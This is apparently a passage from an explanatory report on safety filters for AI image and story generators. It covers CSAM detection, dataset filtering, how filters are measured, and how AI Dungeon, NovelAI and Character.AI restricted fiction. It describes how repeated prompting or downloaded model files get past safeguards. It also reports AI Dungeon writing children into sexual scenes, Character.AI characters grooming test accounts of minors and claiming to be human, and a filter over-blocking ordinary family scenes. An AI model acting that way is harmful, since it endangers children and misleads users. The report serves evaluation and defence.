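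The company checks the picture after generating it, so each block wastes computing power and the user's time. The user may then get a black rectangle, as with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, or a message. Even with the finished picture, the filter cannot determine whether a real person agreed to appear in it, or whether a novelist wants a picture of an amputation for a book.

Story generators are harder to filter because they often display words as the model produces them. OpenAI's moderation service can score a response along with the request, but the scores arrive only when the response is complete. An app that displays text immediately may therefore have to delete a paragraph the reader has already seen. The app can avoid this by holding back the whole passage until it has been scored, but the reader then has to wait on every turn. Because the classifier scores content, it can also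 flag a refusal that discusses violence.

### Matching known illegal images

Some filters check whether a picture is a copy of one that investigators have already identified as CSAM. They use a perceptual hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three of the 64 digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half. Real systems, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, are more elaborate.

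The service compares the fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known material, so it does not need to keep the illegal pictures themselves. Hive's *CSAM Detection* returns every match with a distance, which indicates how much the two pictures differ. The calculation takes little computing power, but a small company may lack access to the lists, which organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children control.

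Matching can only find pictures that someone has already catalogued, and a generator's output is normally new. It is therefore most useful for photographs that users upload, which services can check as soon as they arrive. It can also find generated pictures already in circulation, since the National Center lists those too.

Companies need a classifier to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in new pictures. OpenAI has used one from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on uploads. In November 2026 it released its own, which vetted organisations can use for free and which also estimates whether a picture came from an AI generator. Developers must not send suspected CSAM to OpenAI's general moderation service, which does not check pictures for it.

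In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome the published test results for the new classifier because few such systems have any. Without these results, an organisation cannot sensibly choose a threshold or decide which cases people should review. However, the classifier missed a much larger share of the abuse images labelled as showing Black children than of those labelled as showing children of other racial groups.

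### Warnings, bans and reports

Most blocks only produce an error message, but serious or repeated violations can also affect the user's account. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), when someone tries to find abusive material through ChatGPT, the service shows a warning that explains the consequences and points to sources of help. It then removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, though specialist support remains available. Further violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

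OpenAI took a stricter line in an earlier description of its child-safety work, promising to report all CSAM, including requests for it, and to ban the users responsible immediately. The new warnings presumably cover searches and questions that don't involve uploading such material or asking ChatGPT to produce it, but the boundary matters a great deal to a user who has set off a filter by mistake.

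A person ought to review a case before it leads to the most serious penalties. A reviewer can read the surrounding story, recognise a medical illustration or notice that a run of odd requests came from a child. But a reviewer who has only one picture and a username may have little more information than the classifier had. OpenAI's guide recommends human review for flags that are severe or that the classifier gives high scores. Human review is slow and expensive, it exposes staff to material that can harm their mental health, and it means a stranger may read a private draft.

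Reports of CSAM go to the National Center's CyberTipline. According to OpenAI, a report may include the material itself and information about the user and the child. The National Center reviews the report and sends it to law enforcement. The number of reports does not equal the number of offenders, because one person may be the subject of several reports and OpenAI sometimes files supplementary ones.

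### Removing material from the training data

Even with all these checks, the model itself might still be able to produce the forbidden picture. Developers can try to prevent that by removing some material from its training data. For Images 2.5, OpenAI used classifiers to reduce the amount of harmful and sensitive material in that data, including sexual content involving minors.

Image models can combine things they have learned separately, so removing every illegal picture from the training data would not be enough to stop them from producing new ones. A model can draw an astronaut at a barbecue without having been trained on a picture of one. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might combine the two. Child-safety organisations have therefore recommended removing children from any training collection that contains adult sexual content, and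 Creţu and colleagues report that many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow their recommendations.

The researchers presented their test of this idea at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They first tried more than 20 automatic ways to find the children, including word lists for captions, programs that estimate age from faces, and models that answer questions about pictures. One test set had 10,000 captioned pictures of people, 1,675 of which showed a child.

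The best method found 93.9 percent of the pictures with children, but it also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the pictures without them. It combined a model that examined the picture and caption with the same long word list that flags "celebration" because it contains "brat". In a collection of billions, it would still miss millions of pictures of children. Labelling a collection of that size one picture at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method, though using many computers at once could shorten this.

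The researchers then trained image models from scratch on two collections, with and without filtering. They could not legally or ethically try to produce CSAM, so they used children wearing glasses as a stand-in, and volunteers or other raters judged whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses. The filter had removed about 27 percent of each collection, but a person using a filtered model still needed at most 12 prompts to have a high chance of getting such a picture. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, estimates that filtering added up to about ten prompts. However, the children in the filtered models' pictures looked at least six years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures.

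By the study's measure of difficulty, a filter can make each attempt less likely to succeed and still give little protection, because people can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Suppose, as an invented example, that filtering cuts r from one half to one fifth. A person who wants at least a 95 percent chance of success then needs 14 attempts instead of 5, which would deter someone idly curious but hardly anyone determined.

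Creţu and colleagues conclude that the method offers limited protection for models whose files stay with the company, and none for models that anyone can download. They tested small models with an older design, and used glasses as an imperfect substitute for sexual content. The method would probably protect less with larger collections, since the same filter would leave more children in them. But the tests used no outside filters. On a commercial service, each of those 12 prompts would also have to pass the other checks, and the user could lose the account after repeated attempts.

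Filtering also made the models worse at drawing ordinary things, which would be a serious problem for someone making picture books. They had more trouble with playgrounds, and when asked for a mother, they drew noticeably older women and no babies.

Developers could remove other material instead, but each choice has a drawback. Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier model trained without any pictures of people. It could not be made to draw people, which solved the problem, but most customers would have no use for such a model. Stable Diffusion 2 was trained without the pictures that a classifier had scored as most sexual, but later researchers found that it could still produce explicit ones.

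### Training against unwanted pictures

Developers can also alter a model after its main training. Wang and colleagues built a system that lets an administrator write a narrow rule, such as one against pictures of Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's. The system uses the model to generate pictures that break the rule, then trains a copy of the model to produce more of them. The difference between the copy's parameters and the original's shows roughly which changes encourage such pictures. The system then changes the original's parameters in the opposite direction.

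The aim is to block the fake advertisement while allowing other pictures of Hanks. In a trial with 32 users of Stable Diffusion, the altered model kept 65 percent from getting the forbidden picture within 15 attempts. The others needed on average 8.3 times as many attempts as before. This makes the system useful as an additional obstacle, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a complement to filters.

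This approach produces no error message, because the model still draws something. It also needs no extra computation per picture once the model has been altered. Its weakness is that the parameters for different subjects overlap. Qi and colleagues found that several such methods distorted harmless pictures, including one of a woman walking on a pavement. They were promoting a rival approach, but the problem is plausible, and Wang and colleagues also had to limit interference between rules. For the novelist, a model altered to avoid gore might draw a surgeon badly even in a scene without blood.

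### Copies that users run themselves

On a hosted service, the model runs on the company's computers. Users can reach it only through the company's software, so every request has to go through the filters. The company can also change a filter's threshold for everyone within hours.

If the company publishes the model's files, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The word lists, prompt classifiers and output checks are separate programs, and the person who runs the copy decides whether to use them, as with the safety checker published alongside Stable Diffusion. The company doesn't receive the prompts or pictures, so it can't review them, and there is no account for it to close.

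Measures built into a model remain there when its files are downloaded, but they are weaker than on a hosted service because anyone with the files can change the model. This is why Creţu and colleagues reach different conclusions for the two kinds of release. A website that offers a downloadable model to the public can add its own filters, but these don't apply to someone who runs the same model at home.

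## How can anyone tell whether a filter works?

A company can easily count how many requests its filters block, but the total does not show how many of the blocked requests were actually forbidden, or how many forbidden ones got through. To measure that, someone has to compare the filter's decisions with the correct answers, which usually come from people who have reviewed the material.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

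Each verdict belongs to one of four groups. A filter can block a forbidden item (a true positive, TP) or let it through (a false negative, FN), and it can block a harmless item (a false positive, FP) or let it through (a true negative, TN). Counting the items in each group gives three measures:

- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of forbidden items that the filter catches
- false positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it blocks
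- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of blocked items that were in fact forbidden

Suppose an image service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are forbidden. Its filter has 95 percent recall and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It blocks 950 of the forbidden requests and misses 50. It also blocks 1 percent of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 9,990. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that are forbidden, is therefore 950 ÷ 10,940, or about 8.7 percent.

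The company could raise the threshold so that the filter blocks less:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Forbidden requests caught | 950 | 800 |
| Forbidden requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 44% |

The higher threshold blocks 8,991 fewer harmless requests but lets through 150 more forbidden ones. The lower threshold therefore blocks about 60 more harmless requests for each extra forbidden one it catches. Most people would accept that trade-off to stop CSAM, but few would to keep blood out of a horror story.

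Precision is low in both cases because forbidden requests are rare. With 999 harmless requests for every forbidden one, even a tiny error rate among the harmless ones produces a great many wrongful blocks. If b is the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are forbidden, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then:

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The base rate for the worst material may be far below 1 in 1,000. Thorn's *2025 Impact* lists 415.3 billion files processed by customers of the child-safety organisation and 5,303,413 suspected CSAM files found. If both figures cover the same files, about 1 in 78,000 was suspected CSAM. This is not the true rate, since some suspected files are probably harmless and the tools must have missed some CSAM, and the figures are not specific to AI generators. But at a base rate of 1 in 78,000, even the filter with the higher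 threshold would be right in only about 1 percent of its flags, which is a good reason not to close an account because of one flag.

Rarity also makes overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, almost useless. A filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.9 percent of the time, compared with about 99.0 percent for the filter with the lower threshold.

Developers sometimes combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content by reading a written policy, had an F1 score of 82.9 percent on an older moderation test. The score alone does not show whether the model's mistakes were mostly over-blocking or under-blocking. In the example above, the F1 score is 16 percent at the lower threshold and 57 percent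 at the higher one, so a company that chose the threshold with the better score would let through four times as many forbidden requests.

Showing results at every threshold is more informative. *ROC Curve and Precision-Recall* (Salmon, 2026) explains two common ways to do this, using COVID-19 tests as the example. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, while a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The filter in the earlier example would look excellent on a ROC curve, which does not depend on the base rate. Its poor precision would show only on the precision-recall curve.

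### Combining several filters

Large services run several filters, partly so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of forbidden requests, and the service blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10 percent of the requests that the first one missed, so together they miss 1 percent of all forbidden requests.

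Two filters often make the same mistakes. Classifiers trained on the same photographs, for example, may both misjudge drawings. If the first filter misses 10 percent of forbidden requests and the second misses 60 percent of those, the pair still misses 6 percent, which is not much better than the first filter alone. To know how much a second filter adds, a company has to test it on the material that gets past the first.

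Wrongful blocks add up when filters are combined. If each of two filters blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, together they block almost 2 percent, unless they tend to make the same mistakes. Out of a million requests, 1,000 of them forbidden, one filter would catch 900 forbidden requests and block 9,990 harmless ones. Two independent filters would catch 990 forbidden requests and block nearly 20,000 harmless ones. Five such independent filters would block almost 5 percent of harmless requests, though each blocks only 1 percent by itself.

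Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. OpenAI, for example, uses both image matching and a classifier on uploads. The classifier can recognise new pictures, and matching can catch a known picture that is too blurred or ambiguous for the classifier.

A service can also require two filters to agree before it blocks anything. If each filter has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, and their errors are independent, the pair would catch 810 of the 1,000 forbidden requests and block about 100 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 89 percent, but the service would miss 190 forbidden requests instead of 100.

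This arrangement also saves computing power, because a fast classifier can select the few requests that a slower model needs to examine. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, one such slower model.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

A model card is a short document in which developers describe a model's purpose, training, performance and weaknesses. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published one for its CSAM image classifier. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST has an interest in the launch because it makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI to connect that software to the classifier.

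The lack of such documents was a known problem well before then. François, Mitchell and colleagues wrote in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026) that fewer than five commercial classifiers could detect new abuse images, and that buyers usually couldn't tell how they worked. Some classifiers are trained on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age, which avoids training on illegal material but can miss images that hide the child's face or contain no explicit nudity.

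The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases, which OpenAI used to train and test its classifier. The tests covered photographs and AI-generated images, and OpenAI broke down the results by estimated age, race and sex.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups.

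An overall figure could easily hide this. Suppose 5 percent of the test images showed Black children and the classifier caught 88 percent of the rest. Its overall recall would be 86.7 percent, barely below the 88 percent it would have reached if it had caught images of Black children at the same rate.

The cause is not clear. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the result does not establish that skin tone is responsible. They also expect similar gaps in other classifiers, whose makers have not published comparable figures. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* offers some support for this. It reports that research involving Claudia Peersman of the University of Bristol found that existing detection tools often did worse on victims from underrepresented backgrounds.

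OpenAI also tested the classifier on images users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America. Flagged images would be about twice as likely to show abuse, which is consistent with the drop in flags. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, its precision was 20 percent. If the new one finds the same 200 among 520 flagged images, its precision is 38 percent.

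Doubling precision would help reviewers, who would have to look at about half as many pictures. But precision could have risen from 1 percent to 2 percent or from 40 percent to 80 percent, and both tools could be missing many of the same images.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that sound similar but measure different things:

- At fal, which hosts image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is close to a measure of precision, but only for the pictures the classifier was surest about. Some of the other 28 percent may have been illegal too, if they were already known.
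- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's penalties as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is a measure of recall, for one kind of material.

The card lists several weaknesses. According to ROOST, the classifier does less well on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video. OpenAI also warns that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in live use. This is because precision depends on the base rate, the share of material that is actually abusive. If half the pictures in a test set are abusive, a filter with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate has a precision of 99 percent. The same filter had a precision of only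 8.7 percent in the example with a million requests, where abuse was much rarer. An organisation that planned its staffing from the test result would have far too few reviewers.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

OpenAI's figures are about its own product. A company has an important advantage in testing its own product because it can inspect every stage and see whether a refusal, a prompt filter or an output filter stopped a request. It also has prompts and pictures that outsiders never receive, but it chooses what to test and publish.

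A filter's test results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. OpenAI compared Images 2.5 with the previous version of ChatGPT's image generator on a fixed set of prompts intended to get around its safeguards. Its statistical test considered only the prompts on which the two versions gave different results, which is a sensible way to find out whether a new version is safer. In one set of comparisons, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in how often unsafe pictures reached the user. But this kind of test can't measure how often ordinary customers get an unsafe picture, because they seldom write prompts like these. OpenAI also cautions that an automatic system labelled the results and may have made errors.

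Even the company that runs a filter finds it hard to measure recall in live use, because it has to find the forbidden material that the filter missed. In the worked example with the lower threshold, 989,060 requests pass the filter and only 50 of them are forbidden. If reviewers checked 1,000 of those requests at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding no forbidden ones. They could check more of the requests that scored just below the threshold, but that would not reveal forbidden requests that the filter scored as harmless. This is why recall figures usually come from test sets.

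An outside audit is more independent, and it can test several companies' products with the same prompts. But the auditor usually sees only that a request failed, not which layer stopped it, and cannot learn the base rate among real customers. Small audits also give weak assurance about rare failures. If none of 300 attempts produces a forbidden picture, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence (for n attempts, the limit is about 3 ÷ n). On a service with a million similar requests, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 failures.

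Independent tests of child-protection tools have been especially rare. REPHRAIN, a British research centre, examined five prototype tools meant to protect children in encrypted messaging. Its *Evaluation Report* says this was, to the centre's knowledge, the first independent public evaluation of its kind.

Researchers can also collect pictures and stories that people have posted publicly, to see what real users managed to make, including things that testers might not think to request. One confirmed abusive picture proves that a safeguard failed. But the posts don't show which requests the filter blocked, so researchers can't use them to calculate recall. The collection also leaves out whatever people kept private or moderators removed, and it may be unclear which generator made a picture or whether someone altered it afterwards.

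User complaints are most useful for finding over-blocking. If a hundred novelists complained about the same blocked word, the company would have a good idea of what to fix. It would not know how common the problem is, because most people whose requests fail rephrase them or give up. Complaints also reveal little under-blocking.

Counts of reports to the authorities are the easiest figures to misread. OpenAI's totals count some users more than once and can include one picture several times if it turns up in different places. They also cover uploads and requests, so a report does not necessarily mean the generator produced anything illegal. Not all platforms consistently state whether the material they report is AI-generated, according to Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025), an article on a proposed American law. Reviewers may be unable to tell, and trying to means looking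 longer at disturbing pictures.

A rise in reports can mean more abuse, better detection or greater willingness to report. ROOST notes that a few companies make the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. If those providers adopted better tools, the totals could rise without any increase in abuse. A company that reports nothing may have an excellent safeguard or may not be looking for abuse.

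### Why testing is difficult

Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so outside researchers cannot collect it to test filters. Asking a generator to make it doesn't solve the problem, because the test could itself produce an illegal image. Some laws now allow authorised testing, but researchers without authorisation have had to use substitutes, such as the pictures of children wearing glasses in the study by Creţu and colleagues. A substitute can show whether a method works in principle, but not what share of CSAM a commercial filter catches.

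François and colleagues suggest that a trusted organisation, such as the National Center, could run a closed testing server. It would hold a set of verified images, and developers would submit their classifiers without seeing the images. The server would return results for different kinds of material and groups of children. This would let buyers compare products fairly. The organisation would have to keep adding new material, though, because developers could gradually tune their classifiers to a fixed set, and offenders change what they make.

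The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers in its *AI CSAM Report 2026* to help provide independent audits of AI products before and after launch. ROOST has begun its own research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into how accurate detection tools are. In its model card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests.

Companies have been reluctant to publish results even when they have them. François and colleagues blame this partly on the fear of going first, since an imperfect score looks worse when competitors reveal nothing. Another objection is that publishing a filter's weaknesses could help offenders. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a service should not depend on a single safeguard whose flaws must stay secret. Their reply is convincing for overall scores and results by race, but less so for a detailed account of which alterations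 make a filter fail. A company can leave out that account and still publish the scores.

Even with a legal test set, someone has to decide which images are forbidden, and experts do not always agree. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, asked three specialists from the Dutch police to classify 2,031 images and videos. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

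κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If two reviewers each call half the pictures illegal, they will agree about half the time by chance, so agreeing on 80 percent of pictures gives a kappa of 0.6. The specialists' kappa was 0.670 when they could not see one another's verdicts, and 0.601 for still images. Their kappa rose to 0.893 when they could see earlier verdicts, but this doesn't prove that they became more accurate, because a reviewer may defer to a colleague. Adding a third reviewer revealed disagreement in 8 percent of cases.

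The specialists later explained some of these disagreements. They found age hard to judge, especially across ethnic groups, and often relied on sexual framing rather than nudity alone. They also recognised some pictures by their backgrounds or logos as part of a known series of abuse images, and classified them as CSAM even when the picture itself showed no explicit abuse. A classifier given only that picture may be unable to identify it as CSAM, but a test would still count this as a miss.

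Mistaken labels therefore limit what any test can measure. If 5 percent of the pictures that reviewers label as forbidden are harmless, a perfect filter would pass that 5 percent and appear to have only 95 percent recall. Mistakes in the lists of known abuse images can do more damage because many services use the same lists, so one wrong entry can lead all of them to block a harmless picture.

A third difficulty is that the filters change, and outsiders may not notice until the results change. Even announced changes can quickly make an audit obsolete. OpenAI found significant differences in at least one policy area in its tests of version 2.0 of ChatGPT's image generator and a version of 2.5 released later the same year.

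Auditors can partly deal with this by recording the date and version of each test and repeating the same prompts later. They need to run each prompt many times, because the generators' output varies randomly. If a prompt succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts in March and 12 of 20 in June, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it succeeds in none of the 20 in June, something has very probably changed, but the auditor still can't tell whether the company adjusted a filter or retrained the model.

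## How have story-writing platforms restricted fiction since 2021?

Story platforms have restricted fiction in quite different ways since 2021. AI Dungeon replaced a hurried filter that blocked ordinary family scenes with one meant to stop only the sexual exploitation of children. NovelAI has filtered almost nothing. Character.AI no longer lets minors chat freely with its characters. ChatGPT still has no adult setting for erotic fiction, although OpenAI planned one.

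### AI Dungeon before the filter

Latitude launched AI Dungeon in December 2019 with an earlier OpenAI model and added the more powerful GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

Sexual content caused trouble from the start, partly because the game introduced it unprompted. When some players tried to mount a dragon to ride it, the game wrote a sexual scene instead. Within the first months, players also noticed that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

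Latitude tried filtering by word. An optional safe mode removed suggestions that contained certain words, but some players thought it improved the erotica because the game used euphemisms instead. In 2020 players also noticed that the game was replacing the word "rape" with "respect", which would have changed even references to the crop called rape. Latitude dropped the experiment.

As late as February 2021, Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told Utah Business that the company was more interested in helping players avoid unwanted material than in restricting it. He had no intention of policing what happened in their stories.

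### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI and Latitude describe the start of the crisis differently. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had found players typing prompts that made the game generate sexual encounters involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one". Latitude wrote about two years later, in *OpenAI and Filters*, that it had noticed players publishing such stories and had itself raised the matter with OpenAI. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI was describing what players typed and Latitude what they published.

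Latitude agreed with OpenAI on the ban but objected to the timetable. It says OpenAI let it choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked all sex and fantasy violence. It also feared that OpenAI would cut off the game. Latitude had changed suppliers by the time it wrote this and had an obvious reason to share the blame, but Wired's description of OpenAI's standard filters supports its claim that they would have blocked sex.

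Latitude turned on its own filter on 26 April without telling players, who began to see a message that the AI didn't know what to say. The next day, the company said it was testing a system against sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy characters who appear to be minors.

The filter also blocked a lot of harmless text. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said that when she played a mother, the game wouldn't let her mention her children at all, hug them goodbye or leave for work. The filter also flagged her story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after a swear word. Walton acknowledged that both flags were mistakes. Other players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop".

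Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist, which would explain why it flagged the laptop. The mother's story is harder to explain, because hugging a child goodbye isn't sexual. The filter was triggered either by the mention of children alone or by something much earlier in the story.

Vice also saw screenshots of passages that the filter should have caught but didn't. Neither set of screenshots can be used to estimate an error rate, because players post the most absurd or alarming examples. But Latitude later wrote that false positives made it difficult for even players who understood the rule to create stories, which is stronger evidence that over-blocking was common.

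### Bans and human readers

The first version of the filter also banned accounts automatically, and Latitude later admitted that it had banned some players by mistake. Others lost their accounts over passages the game itself had written. Community members found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt GPT-3 to adventure stories. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI had also trained the underlying model on unsafe data, so the game kept producing forbidden passages.

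Latitude's staff also read flagged stories. They stopped reading if a flag looked wrong, and might go through the player's other stories if it looked right. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases", but players had assumed that nobody would read their private adventures.

Around the same time, a security researcher revealed a flaw that had exposed every story in the game. He analysed 188,000 adventures from four days in April and found that 31 percent contained words suggesting that they were sexually explicit. Counting words is a crude method, but even a rough estimate makes the players' alarm understandable. If a filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of those explicit stories, Latitude's staff would have had about 580 private stories to read from that sample alone, all of them allowed by the rules.

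Most of the players who spoke to journalists accepted that Latitude had to do something about sexual stories involving children, and many objected mainly to having their stories read. One player, who had written an estimated million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed. Another worried that Latitude would gradually extend the ban to other material. A third, who had been sexually abused as a child, used the game to work through the abuse because players could pause or edit a scene at any point. For such a player, letting strangers read the stories takes away more than entertainment, and an automatic filter can hardly distinguish this use from the use it is meant to prevent.

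### The leaked stories

The fear that people would read users' stories proved justified on 27 May 2021, when Latitude learned that someone had posted around 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the excerpts to a contractor at another firm, Taskup.

OpenAI had been sending text to a data-labelling company, which used Taskup. The contractor labelled text so that OpenAI could learn to identify sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI shared the AI Dungeon stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Latitude thinks the player may have typed real names and places into an adventure, and says the information never became public. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the data-labelling company.

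Latitude did not tell its players promptly, which it calls a mistake. It blames the delay on its lawyers, who wanted to finish notifying European data protection authorities first, and on OpenAI, which at the time had to approve Latitude's public statements.

Improving a classifier puts players' privacy at risk because people have to read the examples it learns from. Companies can remove names and ask players for permission first, but a story may still contain details that identify its writer.

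### What changed in August 2021

In August, Latitude ended manual review and stopped blocking players who triggered OpenAI's filter. The game instead sent those requests to Latitude's own models, according to an announcement quoted by Techdirt. Latitude warned that these responses would be slower.

This was a clever compromise because OpenAI's filter blocked some material that Latitude's policy allowed. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI could keep such material off its models without stopping the story. If the filter wrongly flagged a sword fight or a love scene, the player waited a little longer but could carry on. The arrangement depended on Latitude having its own models, which many small companies that rent someone else's model don't have.

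### AI Dungeon now

AI Dungeon's main filter is now meant to block only content that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children, according to Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?*. Under what Latitude calls its "Walls Approach", the filter stops the model from generating such content, and no employee sees what the player wrote. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* makes exceptions for support requests where the player gives permission and for feedback the player chooses to submit.

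The new approach addresses the players' main objection, but it makes the filter harder to evaluate. Because Latitude doesn't read private stories, it can learn about wrongful blocks only from players who complain, and it has little chance of finding forbidden passages that the filter misses. Latitude wrote in 2023 that players rarely had trouble with the filters any more, but it gave no figures.

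Players can also limit other material by choosing one of three safety levels, Safe, Moderate or Mature. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* says that Safe is meant to prevent sexual, hateful, violent or upsetting content, and that Moderate reduces some of it. Latitude compares the levels to the American film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. The setting controls only what the AI generates, so a player on Safe can still open a scenario written for adults.

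Latitude has used Hive's classifiers to score text during play. An online lesson for developers, *moderation & safety*, describes another method, in which each filter level has its own custom policy for Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text according to written categories. Players choose the level under both methods. This works well for adults who dislike gore, but it protects curious thirteen-year-olds poorly because they can choose a looser level.

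Published stories face additional rules. Published scenarios carry age ratings, and even one mention of more mature material raises the rating. Private and unlisted stories are exempt from these rules, but the filter that stops the AI from generating prohibited content still applies to them.

### NovelAI

NovelAI started as a response to the events of April 2021. It first used GPT-Neo, a freely available model, so OpenAI had no control over its stories. It has since trained its own models, including Kayra, making it more independent than Latitude was in 2021.

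What Gao and colleagues found in late 2024 is still the best evidence of how little NovelAI filters. Its users are unlikely to have a scene blocked because it contains both a family and a swear word. But with so little filtering during the story, NovelAI can only protect minors by keeping them out when they sign up or pay.

### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI users write characters as well as talk to them. By 2025, the platform had more than 28 million monthly users and 18 million characters, according to ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). When the campaign group's researchers published a character, it appeared immediately, apparently without a safety review. The company therefore relied heavily on filtering conversations. In December 2024, it announced limits on what teenagers could write to characters and what the characters could reply.

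The researchers tested those limits in 2025. Adults created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15, registering the 12-year-old as 13 because the platform did not accept anyone younger. They chose ten popular characters to suit each child's interests and talked to each one for 15 minutes, mentioning the child's age in the first five minutes. They then held conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 characters that responded most like a real conversation partner.

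In about 50 hours, they recorded 669 harmful replies:

| Kind of harm | Replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The first group included adult characters who simulated sexual acts with the child or told the child to hide the relationship from parents. The filters did not block these exchanges, even though both the account and the conversation identified the user as a minor. The exchanges clearly broke the company's promises to teenagers.

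The researchers counted 669 harmful replies but did not report how many replies they received in total, so the filters' failure rate can't be calculated. In some conversations, they raised sensitive topics that a teenager might not have raised. They also dropped the dullest characters after the first round, as a teenager probably would. The total includes replies such as a character's claim to be human, which can mislead a child but which a sexual content filter isn't designed to detect. The test had no adult accounts for comparison, so it can't measure how much the teenage limits removed.

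Character.AI soon gave up on making open-ended chat suitable for minors. On 29 October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose access to it by 25 November and would be limited to two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025). eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says they can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one of these replacements as a visual adventure in which the user chooses how the plot develops. Such a story should be easier to check than one in which the user can type anything.

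The ban depends on Character.AI knowing who is under 18. While the company was introducing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users simply entered their own date of birth. The company's new system estimates age partly from the characters a user chats with, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. This could catch a thirteen-year-old who claims to be 30 but talks only to cartoon heroes. It may also mistake an adult with the same taste for a minor, or a teenager who prefers characters aimed at adults for an adult.

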